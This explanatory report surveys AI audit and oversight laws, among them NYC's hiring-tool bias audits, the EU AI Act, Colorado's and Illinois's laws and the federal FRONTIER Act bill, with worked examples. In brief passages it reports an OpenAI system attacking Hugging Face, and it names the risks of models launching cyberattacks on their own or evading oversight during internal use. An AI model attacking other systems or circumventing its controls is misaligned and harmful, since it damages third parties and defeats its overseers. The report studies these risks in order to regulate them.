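# Mandatory Audits, Independent Oversight and Public Safety Duties for AI

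## What an AI audit is and where the law now requires one

An AI audit is a check of an AI system, or of the company behind it, by an outside party that applies stated criteria and signs a report. AI companies have bought such audits voluntarily for some years, and a few laws have required them for narrow uses. New York City, for example, has required employers to commission yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. In 2026 lawmakers turned to the developers of frontier models, the general-purpose models that take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Illinois enacted an audit requirement for the leading developers in July, and a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would create a national one. Both address catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury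 of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a listed kind. One listed kind is a cyberattack that the model carries out on its own.

### Audit, evaluation, assessment and certification

People use "assessment," "evaluation," "audit" and "verification" of AI almost interchangeably. The Center for Democracy and Technology, in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), groups all four, when done by outsiders, as closely related forms of third-party assessment. The differences matter in a statute because each word commits someone to a different claim. A hiring tool that reads applications and gives a recruiter a shortlist illustrates these differences.

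Suppose a tester feeds the tool 1,000 applications from men and 1,000 from women with matching qualifications, and the tool shortlists 500 of the men and 350 of the women. The selection rate is 35% for women and 50% for men, so the women's rate is 0.70 times the men's. This test is an evaluation, which measures what the system does without judging whether the result is acceptable.

An audit needs a criterion, such as the rule of thumb US employment regulators have long used that each group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The tool fails that criterion because its ratio is 0.70, below the 0.80 threshold, and an auditor who reports this signs their name to the finding. A criterion can also concern something other than the tool's output, such as the vendor's written promise to retest the tool after every update. In that case the auditor reads test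 logs, interviews staff and may never run the tool. This is a compliance audit, which checks whether a company did what the law or its own published rules say.

An adequacy assessment is a judgement of whether the vendor's precautions are good enough, regardless of what the vendor promised. No single number is enough to decide this. If the vendor retested after every update, as promised, but its tests never covered older applicants, it would pass the compliance audit but could well fail the adequacy assessment.

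Certification adds a recognised body's statement that the tool meets a standard, which other people can rely on. An employer can then buy the tool without reading the audit report. This is convenient, but dangerous if the standard is weak or the vendor has changed the tool since certification.

The FRONTIER Act uses "audit" for a yearly check of whether a developer followed its frontier AI framework, the document that sets out how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It uses "assessment" for a judgement of adequacy by an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the government for this purpose. The Illinois law requires only the compliance audit.

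### Who does the checking

The vendor of the hiring tool can test it before release. The vendor's engineers know the system best and can fix faults the day they find them, but they answer to managers who want to sell it. An employer considering the tool can try it on past applicants. The employer has good reason to look for faults that could lead to a lawsuit, less reason to look for faults that harm rejected applicants who will never learn why they were rejected, and no reason to share the results with other employers.

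A third party is an assessor that is neither the developer nor its customer. It may be an accounting firm, a research nonprofit or a government office. One example is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, the center has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate models before their public release. The agreements are voluntary and provide for evaluations in the narrow sense.

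An outside auditor is not necessarily independent, because the developer will usually choose and pay the auditor. The FRONTIER Act would therefore forbid any payment that depends on the audit's result and bar the developer and its auditor from holding a financial interest in each other.

### Why disclosure alone may not be enough

The first frontier AI laws in the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both of 2025, rely on making developers publish their safety frameworks. CSIS found the same measure, often with redactions, in all nine state bills, international codes and industry proposals it compared. The case for requiring more than publication starts with those redactions. A full account of how a company stops its model from helping to make a biological weapon would also help anyone trying to get around the safeguard. A developer therefore has an honest reason to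 withhold the passages an outsider would need, but a dishonest developer can give the same reason. Under the FRONTIER Act, the public would read a redacted framework, while the auditor would read the full version, on the developer's premises if the developer insisted.

Most readers couldn't interpret much of the full text anyway. To understand a statement that a model scored below a danger threshold on a test of laboratory skills, a reader must know how hard the testers tried to draw out those skills and whether the test resembles the real task. An expert auditor can ask about both, but the Center for Democracy and Technology notes that it remains notoriously hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to measure.

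A developer that reports on its own model chooses which tests to run, which results to publish and how to word them. The FRONTIER Act would make it unlawful to knowingly mislead in the report that accompanies a new model, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. But the ban would not cover a test that nobody ran, and catching a false statement requires someone with access to the facts. The Center for Democracy and Technology says outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise. The word "could" seems right, because the claim rests mainly on incentives.

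Disclosure rules also leave companies free to promise very little. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) quotes one such commitment from a published framework: "we may also solicit external expert input". Because of the word "may", the company keeps this commitment whether or not it seeks outside input, so an auditor cannot test compliance.

The main objection to mandatory audits is that they may be expensive and give false reassurance. When Illinois debated its law, the trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress argued that the audit requirement was premature because there were no certified auditors, settled methods or agreed safety standards. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights calls this argument weak, saying that audits do not begin until 2028, which leaves time to build an auditing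 profession, and that the law requires only a check of the developer's own commitments, which is much easier than judging whether a model is safe.

The reply on timing is reasonable, though it is a forecast. The other reply answers the complaint about feasibility but makes the worry about reassurance worse. An auditor can confirm that a company kept its promises, but if those promises are vague, the public learns almost nothing about danger from a clean report. Newspapers and investors may still take the report as evidence of safety. Financial auditing, the usual model for these proposals, has the same problem. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* cites the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after it signed off on Enron's books as proof of how much an auditor stakes on its signature, but that signature was also worthless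 to the people who had relied on it.

The fee is probably the smaller burden of an audit for companies that spend billions of dollars on AI. The larger burden may be the time it takes from the few people able to do this work, who would otherwise be doing safety research or testing models directly.

### From a roadmap to a statute

In December 2021 the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation set out a roadmap for an "AI assurance" industry of businesses that test AI systems and vouch for them. The roadmap aimed to grow a market for these services but did not require anyone to buy them. Calls to make audits mandatory came in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. In March, an open letter urging a pause in training the largest models also called for a system of auditing and certification. In May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that he would require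 independent audits.

California's legislature tried first with SB 1047, which would have placed duties on developers, the firms that supply them with computing power, and auditors. It would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 after strong opposition from industry. He then commissioned an expert report, published in June 2025, that proposed third-party evaluation of models, among other steps.

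Audit requirements were contested in both California and New York, and neither state's final law includes one. In California, Senator Scott Wiener followed SB 1047 with the lighter SB 53. According to CSIS, legislators added a duty to retain an outside evaluator in July 2025 but removed it before the final text, which Newsom signed that September. An early version of New York's RAISE Act also required audits. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights reports that the clause quietly disappeared during months of negotiation under heavy industry influence, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act without it in December 2025. On outside evaluation, both laws now require developers only to disclose whether they used a third party.

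Illinois kept the audit clause in SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Trade groups opposed the bill, as they had the others, but Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. That split in the industry probably helped the bill pass, as did its fairly moderate audit requirement, which checks a company against its own framework. This fits CSIS's broader finding that the heaviest state proposals have failed while those close to existing industry practice have become law. A Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, contains a similar mandate but is not close to passage.

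Three 2026 measures in California and Virginia concern AI auditors, but none requires AI developers to undergo an audit. The Transparency Coalition, which advocated for these measures, says the California law SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups to write standards for independent verification organizations (IVOs). It says a second California law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study how the state might license IVOs, and a bill could follow in early 2027.

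The EU AI Act of June 2024 does not require third-party evaluation of the largest models either, as CSIS points out. It does require high-risk AI systems, such as hiring tools, to undergo a conformity assessment, which is a check against legal requirements before sale. In many cases, the provider may carry out this assessment itself.

### The FRONTIER Act and its politics

The federal bill grew out of a larger one. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It combined twice-yearly audits of the leading developers with a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. The freeze drew most of the criticism. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported opposition from labor unions and consumer advocates,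 and a rejection by House Democrats within hours of the release. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group criticized the draft for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Seven weeks later, the sponsors put the frontier provisions in a separate bill, as Baeza Garcia reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). Obernolte introduced H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July with five cosponsors from both parties. They argued for one national standard instead of differing state rules, and for a regulatory burden that rises with the size of the developer. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, stressed in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that the bill would apply to only a handful of companies.

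The new bill, the FRONTIER Act, would still override, or pre-empt, some state laws. Under section 9, no state could adopt or enforce a law that puts "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing or incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, rules for businesses that use AI, protections for children and control over their own purchasing. The bill therefore seems to displace fewer kinds of state law than the June draft, but it has no expiry date, whereas the draft had a three-year limit.

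The Illinois audit requirement is the one most clearly at risk of pre-emption. Its defenders could argue that an obligation already on the books is not "new", though the ban on enforcing such laws as well as adopting them suggests otherwise. Section 9 has no delayed start, so pre-emption would begin on enactment, while developers would have up to a year to arrange their first federal compliance audit. Adequacy assessments would start later still, because they become mandatory only a year after the government licenses the first IVO with capacity to take on work. If no such body ever qualified, they would never be required. However, the federal regime would eventually require more than Illinois does, and state attorneys general who opted in could receive reports and sue developers under the federal act.

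OpenAI supported parts of the bill in September, when Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, backed the audit requirement at a roundtable with lawmakers in Washington. CBS News, in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, described this as the company's first support for such a federal mandate, although Altman had expressed similar views in his 2023 Senate testimony. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the IVO model, also welcomed the bill and wants to keep refining it. Fathom takes no corporate donations, but it obviously favors its own idea. After an OpenAI system attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and a cosponsor, wanted to add rules on containing models. Kelley reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) that Subramanyam was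 pressing for a September markup, the committee session at which members amend a bill and vote on it.

The bill has not become law. It was introduced and referred to two House committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action after that. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The White House preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September, leading AI executives signed an accord on frontier model safety with President Trump. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills the same month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In October, the President set up a task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days (Lau and colleagues, *October 2026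 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the midterm elections of 3 November, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed lapses then, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again in a House led by the party that rejected the June draft. An audit mandate could fare better there than pre-emption. It is much less clear whether Republicans or the companies would still support an audit mandate without pre-emption.

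The table sets out the regimes as they stood in early December 2026, including the laws that stop short of a mandate.

| Jurisdiction and measure | Legal status | Who is audited | How often | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Law, in force | Automated hiring tools that employers use | Yearly | Enforcement since July 2023 |
| EU, AI Act (high-risk systems) | Law, 2024 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, often by self-assessment | Before sale, and again after major changes | In phases, by type of system |
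| California, SB 53 | Law, signed September 2025 | Nobody; developers disclose any use of third parties | – | – |
| New York State, RAISE Act | Law, signed December 2025 | Nobody; the audit clause is gone | – | – |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Law, signed 6 July 2026 | Leading frontier developers (compliance audit) | Yearly | Law in force 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Laws, 2026 | Nobody; standards for IVOs and a register of auditors | – | – |
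| Virginia, HB 797 | Law, 2026 | Nobody; a study of IVO licensing | – | Licensing bill possible in early 2027 |
| United States, FRONTIER Act, section 4 | Bill, introduced 23 July 2026 | Large frontier developers (compliance audit) | Yearly | Within one year of enactment, or 90 days after a developer qualifies, if later |
| United States, FRONTIER Act, section 5 | Same bill | Very large frontier developers (adequacy assessment by an IVO) | At least every six months | Within one year of the first suitable IVO licence, or 90 days after a developer qualifies, if later |

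## Which companies and which uses of AI are covered

Lawmakers can set the scope of an AI law in two ways. They can list uses in which a bad decision seriously harms someone, such as hiring, lending, medicine and policing, and regulate every system sold for those uses, however simple. Or they can regulate the most powerful models and the companies that build them, however customers use the models. The EU AI Act does both. Colorado regulates by use, and so does New York City, but only for hiring tools. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act regulate by the power of the model and the size of its developer.

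Measures of computing power and lists of uses cannot replace each other. A credit-scoring program that refuses loans to thousands of people for bad reasons may run on a laptop, so no measure of computing power would identify it. A list of uses would miss a general-purpose model that could help someone build a biological weapon, because the model has no single intended use.

### The EU's high-risk list

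An AI system can become high-risk by two routes, which the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out. One runs through product safety law. It catches an AI system that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. Software that reads scans for signs of cancer will usually enter this way, as a medical device. The other route is Annex III of the Act, a list of uses in eight areas:

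- biometrics, including remote identification and emotion recognition
- critical infrastructure, such as electricity, water and road traffic
- education, including admissions and marking
- employment, from recruitment to dismissal
- essential services, including credit scoring, life and health insurance, and public benefits
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- courts and elections

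The headings are broader than the coverage. As the law firm Cuatrecasas reads the draft guidelines, an AI system for critical infrastructure is covered only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity, which excludes systems that only inform operators, improve efficiency or handle cybersecurity.

A provider can also take a system off the list if it poses no significant risk and does only a limited job: a narrow procedural task, improving work that a person has finished, spotting patterns in past human decisions, or preparing material for a human assessment. A program that converts job applications to a common format could qualify. Cuatrecasas notes that a system is always high-risk if it profiles people, meaning that it evaluates them automatically from their personal data. The hiring tool that gives a recruiter a shortlist does this, so it could not be taken off the list.

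In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, narrowed the product route. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or user assistance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. For example, software that plans a lift's stops to save energy would probably not count, but software that keeps the doors from closing on a passenger still would. The Omnibus also exempted machinery from most of the Act. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

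The same law postponed the high-risk duties. Duties for Annex III uses now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, which was only six days away when the Omnibus took effect. Duties for AI in regulated products now apply from 2 August 2028. The EU said it delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. Other parts of the Act kept their dates, so the National Law Review reasonably warns companies against treating the delay as a general pause in AI regulation.

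Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption depends on when the first unit of a given type and model went on the market, so a vendor could launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling identical copies for years. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. The exemption gives vendors a reason to launch early and to put off redesigns, including those that would make a system safer. How much this matters depends on what regulators treat as a significant change, because most vendors update their software often.

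The Act applies to providers wherever they are based, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A Texas company that sells a hiring tool in France is covered like any other provider.

### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed an AI Act in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. The original would have required companies with high-risk systems to use reasonable care and complete yearly impact assessments. The replacement drops both requirements, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Governor Jared Polis signed the new law on 14 May 2026. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (May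 2026).

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers automated technology that materially influences a decision about a person in education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. The technology's output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. A recruiter who makes the final choice from a ranked list is therefore still using a covered system. The law has no size threshold.

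Exemptions in Colorado's law remove much of this coverage. The law largely exempts hospitals, health insurers and their contractors, except when they hire people or, with lighter duties, when they decide who gets financial help with medical bills. It also exempts medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration oversees. Insurers subject to Colorado's separate rules on algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business. The law therefore covers hiring and lending, very little of medicine and, because policing is not on its list, no police work. The EU list covers all four. Colorado requires companies to provide documentation, notices and a chance of human review, but it does not require an audit.

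### Tests based on the model and its developer

The frontier laws determine coverage first by training compute, the number of operations it takes to train a model. The American measures add a test of the developer's finances. Illinois modelled most of its act on California's and New York's laws, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its audit requirement to a "large frontier developer". The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives has two tiers, and only developers in the upper tier would face adequacy assessments.

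| Category | Training compute | Developer's finances, with affiliates | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois: large frontier developer | Over 10^26 operations | Revenue over $500 million | Previous calendar year |
| FRONTIER Act (bill): large frontier developer | Over 10^26 operations | Revenue over $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Previous 36 months, retested monthly |
| FRONTIER Act (bill): very large frontier developer | Over 10^26 operations | Revenue over $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Previous 36 months, retested monthly |
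| EU AI Act: general-purpose model with systemic risk | Over 10^25 operations | No test | – |

The federal amounts are three-year totals, while the Illinois figure is annual, so the federal amounts are lower than they look in comparison. A developer with revenue of $500 million every year, the most it can have without becoming "large" in Illinois, takes in $1.5 billion over three years. That is 30 times the federal revenue minimum for a large developer, but less than a third of the minimum for a very large one. AI spending here means money for developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI. The definition does not mention the cost of running a finished model for customers.

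The EU's compute threshold is a tenth of the American one. The EU presumes that a model above its threshold poses systemic risk, but the provider can argue that it does not, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Providers of models classified as posing systemic risk must test them and report serious incidents.

### Four invented companies

Aldous sells a leading chatbot. Lowmoor is a research lab with rich investors and few customers. Castell runs a profitable business on a model it trained unusually cheaply. Pickwell, a twelve-person firm, sells a tool for ranking job applicants, built on another company's model. In the table, we assume that the FRONTIER Act has passed and that Aldous, Lowmoor and Castell offer their models in the EU.

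| Company | Largest training run | Revenue: last year / 36 months | AI spending, 36 months | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act | EU systemic-risk duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aldous | 5 × 10^26 | $8 billion / $15 billion | $40 billion | Yes | Very large | Yes |
| Lowmoor | 2 × 10^26 | $40 million / $70 million | $2.5 billion | No | Large | Yes |
| Castell | 4 × 10^25 | $900 million / $2 billion | $1.5 billion | No | Not covered | Yes |
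| Pickwell | None | $3 million / $7 million | Under $1 million | No | Not covered | No |

Lowmoor is exempt from the Illinois audit because its revenue is less than a tenth of the threshold, although its model took twice the computing needed to count as "frontier". It would still have the duties Illinois gives every frontier developer, such as publishing basic facts about a new model and reporting critical safety incidents. Under the FRONTIER Act it would need a yearly compliance audit. But if Lowmoor had earned $45 million over the three years instead of $70 million, it would also fall outside the federal tier, even if it had spent $20 billion.

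If a retailer with $20 billion in revenue owned Lowmoor, Illinois would add the retailer's revenue to Lowmoor's and require the audit. The federal bill also counts affiliates, but it defines them as entities that control one another "through an intermediary". Read literally, that definition leaves out a parent company that owns a lab directly. The omission looks like a drafting error, which the sponsors could fix by changing one line.

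Castell meets every financial threshold for a large developer, but neither American regime covers it because its training run was too small. Only the EU treats its model as a possible danger to the public.

Pickwell, the smallest of the four, is the only one whose product is clearly on the lists of uses. From January 2027 it must tell its Colorado customers about the tool's intended uses, training data and known limitations. In the EU the tool becomes high-risk in December 2027, unless Pickwell launched it before then and does not change its design. The EU simplifies the paperwork for small firms but does not exempt them. Pickwell may carry out the conformity assessment itself.

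### Whether compute still tracks danger

The argument for a compute threshold is mostly practical. Before training starts, a developer can estimate how many operations it will take, and nobody has to agree first on which abilities are dangerous. Larger training runs have also tended to produce more capable models.

But as training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability. Suppose the amount needed halves every year. Matching today's 10^26 model would then take 5 × 10^25 operations next year and about 10^25 a little over three years from now. Castell's model might already be as capable as Lowmoor's. Developers can also get more out of a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers a question, and none of that compute counts as training. Cheaper hardware will cause the opposite error by letting more companies train past 10^26, even if their models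 are behind the frontier and fairly harmless.

The FRONTIER Act deals with only one of these errors. The Commerce Department would review the thresholds at least every two years, taking into account advances in algorithms and hardware, but could only raise them. If dangerous models became cheaper to train, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them. This limit assures companies that the regulator can't extend the rules to more of them on its own, and it may have helped win votes. It still seems backwards for a law about catastrophic risk, because missing a dangerous developer would do far more harm than auditing a harmless one. The European Commission can amend the EU threshold without new legislation. Illinois sets its figures in statute, and the state's emergency management agency must recommend any updates in a yearly report, the first due by January 2029.

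The tests also apply only to general-purpose models. A system that only designs proteins is not covered, however much compute it took, even if it would help someone make a biological weapon.

### Revenue thresholds and competition

The usual argument for a revenue threshold is that an audit costs a small company proportionally more than a large one, so requiring audits of every company would protect incumbents. This argument has force under the Illinois definition of a frontier model, which counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning (further training to adapt a model). A start-up that downloads a free model of Lowmoor's size and fine-tunes it for a few thousand dollars may therefore legally have a frontier model, but the revenue threshold exempts it from the audit.

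The argument is much weaker for a company like Lowmoor. A lab that has spent $2.5 billion in three years can afford an auditor, and having few customers doesn't make its model safer. The federal bill's $50 million revenue floor also does little for competition. The spending test already excludes every small company, so the floor can only help labs that spend at least $1 billion but have less than $50 million in revenue. Dropping the floor would bring those labs under the bill. Spending is a better measure than revenue because a developer pays for a training run before it can sell the result.

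A model can also pose risks before its developer earns enough revenue to be covered. In Illinois, a developer whose revenue first passes $500 million during 2028 becomes "large" on 1 January 2029, and its audit duty starts 90 days later. By then, its most capable model may have been on sale for a year. The federal test is monthly and would cover a fast-growing company sooner.

### Models used only inside a company

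A developer may use a new model internally for months before release, for example to write code or run experiments. If the model evades its controls during that time, it can cause harm even if no customer has access.

Illinois covers internal use most explicitly. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to someone outside the developer, so internal use does not trigger the public report that accompanies a release. But a large developer's framework must explain how the developer manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of those risks. The audit covers compliance with both duties.

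The FRONTIER Act would require developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide whether to use a model internally. The act has no counterpart to the Illinois clause on circumventing oversight, though the Commerce Department could add one when it writes the minimum requirements for frameworks. The EU's duties for general-purpose models begin when a provider places a model on the EU market, so a developer that uses its strongest model only internally can largely avoid them.

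The EU and Colorado treat in-house tools for listed uses differently. A bank that builds a credit scorer for its own loans is a provider under EU law, because it puts the system into service. In Colorado, the same bank does not have a developer's duties but, as the system's user, must still notify loan applicants.

### When companies classify themselves

Under all these laws, the company first decides for itself whether it is covered. In the EU, that decision depends on the system's intended purpose, which the provider must describe clearly and unambiguously, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. A vendor could try to avoid coverage by calling a ranking tool a "workflow assistant". The Commission's guidelines should make this harder. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that national authorities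 are expected to follow the Commission's approach.

The EU also requires a provider that exempts a system on the Annex III list to document its reasoning before sale, show it to the authorities on request and enter the system in an EU database. The Omnibus kept the database entry but removed the short summary of the provider's grounds. An outsider can now see that a company claimed an exemption and under which condition, but not why it thought the condition applied.

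Colorado exempts a general chatbot if nobody markets or intends it for decisions about people and its terms of use forbid using it for such decisions. This protects the chatbot's maker fairly well. An employer that ignores the terms and ranks applicants with the chatbot probably loses the exemption, since the employer intends that use, but rejected applicants would first have to find out that the employer had used the chatbot.

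Frontier developers classify themselves by revenue and compute. Revenue is fairly easy to check if a company publishes accounts, but compute is harder to check because the records are inside the company. From January 2027, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in Illinois. An earlier version of the bill, the engrossed text from the Illinois General Assembly, has the state publish a list of those who file and allows a penalty of $1,000 for each day without a filing. A full year of penalties would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of any company large enough to owe it. The list may encourage filing more than the penalty does, since rivals and former employees could notice who is missing. But the statement covers the company's identity, owners and contacts, and doesn't have to mention compute unless the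 state agency asks for it. A developer that put its largest training run at 9 × 10^25 operations would not have to file, and no one outside the company could easily check that figure.

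## What the auditor checks the system or company against

Lawmakers have given auditors four kinds of criteria to check a system or company against: a fixed number, a technical standard, the company's own promises, and a judgement of whether its precautions are good enough. A fixed number is the easiest to check. Judging whether the precautions are good enough comes closest to what the public wants to know, but competent assessors may disagree.

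### New York City's fixed number

Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool in New York City unless an independent auditor has done a bias audit of it within the past year. The audit's main measure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If a tool advances 40% of men and 28% of women, the women's impact ratio is 0.28 ÷ 0.40 = 0.70, which is below the 0.80 threshold in the four-fifths rule of thumb. The auditor repeats the calculation by race or ethnicity and for combinations of race and sex.

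Many tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. This can mislead if the employer interviews only the top scorers. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 520 men and 480 women land above the median. The published ratio of the women's share to the men's is 0.92. If the employer then interviews the top 100, of whom 65 are men and 35 are women, the ratio of interview rates, which is the one that matters to applicants, is 0.54.

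New York City's bias audit law sets no passing score. Under the official guidance, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law doesn't require employers to take any specific action when an audit points to discrimination, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The auditor calculates a number that nobody has to judge, so the procedure is closer to an evaluation than to an audit. Instead of setting a standard, lawmakers required employers to post a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool, hoping that applicants would avoid biased tools and employers would stop buying them.

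### How employers could stay outside the law

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants in the autumn of 2023, a few months after enforcement began. The students searched as a job applicant would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted a report. The sample leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the rates may differ for other kinds of work.

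The researchers could not say whether the 5% rate meant mass law-breaking, because each employer decides whether the city's rules cover its tool, and nobody outside can see how it weighs the tool's output. The rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a human's. If two employers buy the same ranking tool from Pickwell, the invented twelve-person vendor, one that ranks applicants by score alone needs an audit, while one that gives the score 40% of the weight and an interview 60% does not.

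An employer with no audit on its website may have no such tool, may have one that the rules exempt, or may be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". An outsider can count only the employers that comply. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it had chosen not to use such tools for its New York jobs, although it used them elsewhere. The law changed how that company hired, but whether the change helped applicants depends on how biased its human recruiters are.

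Employers also had a reason to hide bad results. An employer that posts a ratio of 0.70 gives evidence to federal regulators and rejected applicants' lawyers, and the law offers it no protection in return. The fine for a single continuing violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination suit can cost far more. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, score below 0.8, and several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The auditors' accounts are not measurements, but they are consistent with employers' incentive to hide bad results.

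### What the published audits measured

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) built a later and larger collection from every bias audit they could find up to early November 2024. It contains 116 audits in 44 reports and covers about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding of nine in 386, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios and a single low one puts it in the 53%. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together.

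Auditors applied the formula differently. An impact ratio can't exceed 1 if the auditor divides by the highest rate, but 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. The rules also let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and this often removed Native American and Pacific Islander applicants.

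Missing data was a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the city forbids auditors to infer it. Suppose the tool advances 40% of men and 170 of 500 women, or 34%, for a ratio of 0.85. Another 100 applicants did not state their sex. If all of them were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would be 170 ÷ 600, or 28%, and the ratio would fall to 0.71. If the tool advanced them all, the ratio would rise to 1.13. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such bounds for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, which assigns every unknown applicant to one group. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, 28% of the ratios could have been below 0.8.

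A ratio may also be based on data that has little to do with the employer that posts it. An auditor can pool records from several employers that use the same tool, and readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer posting the ratio. When there are too few records, the auditor can use test data, as 16% of the reports did. In some of these audits, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. An audit of random scores will usually find equal treatment, even if the tool treats real applicants unequally.

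New York fixed the formula but deliberately set no requirements for test data, to allow for "flexibility and development of best practices". Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, make the broader point that the rules largely left the auditor to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### Two years of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The department had checked the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The staff also made test calls to the city's 311 helpline,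 and 75% of them never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was advised to take the complaint to the employer. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits and benefits when employers expect tougher enforcement, but their account agrees with the law firm's.

All 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers known to have posted an audit. The gap between one problem and 17 therefore shows that the department read audits badly, but it is not evidence about the much larger number of employers that posted none.

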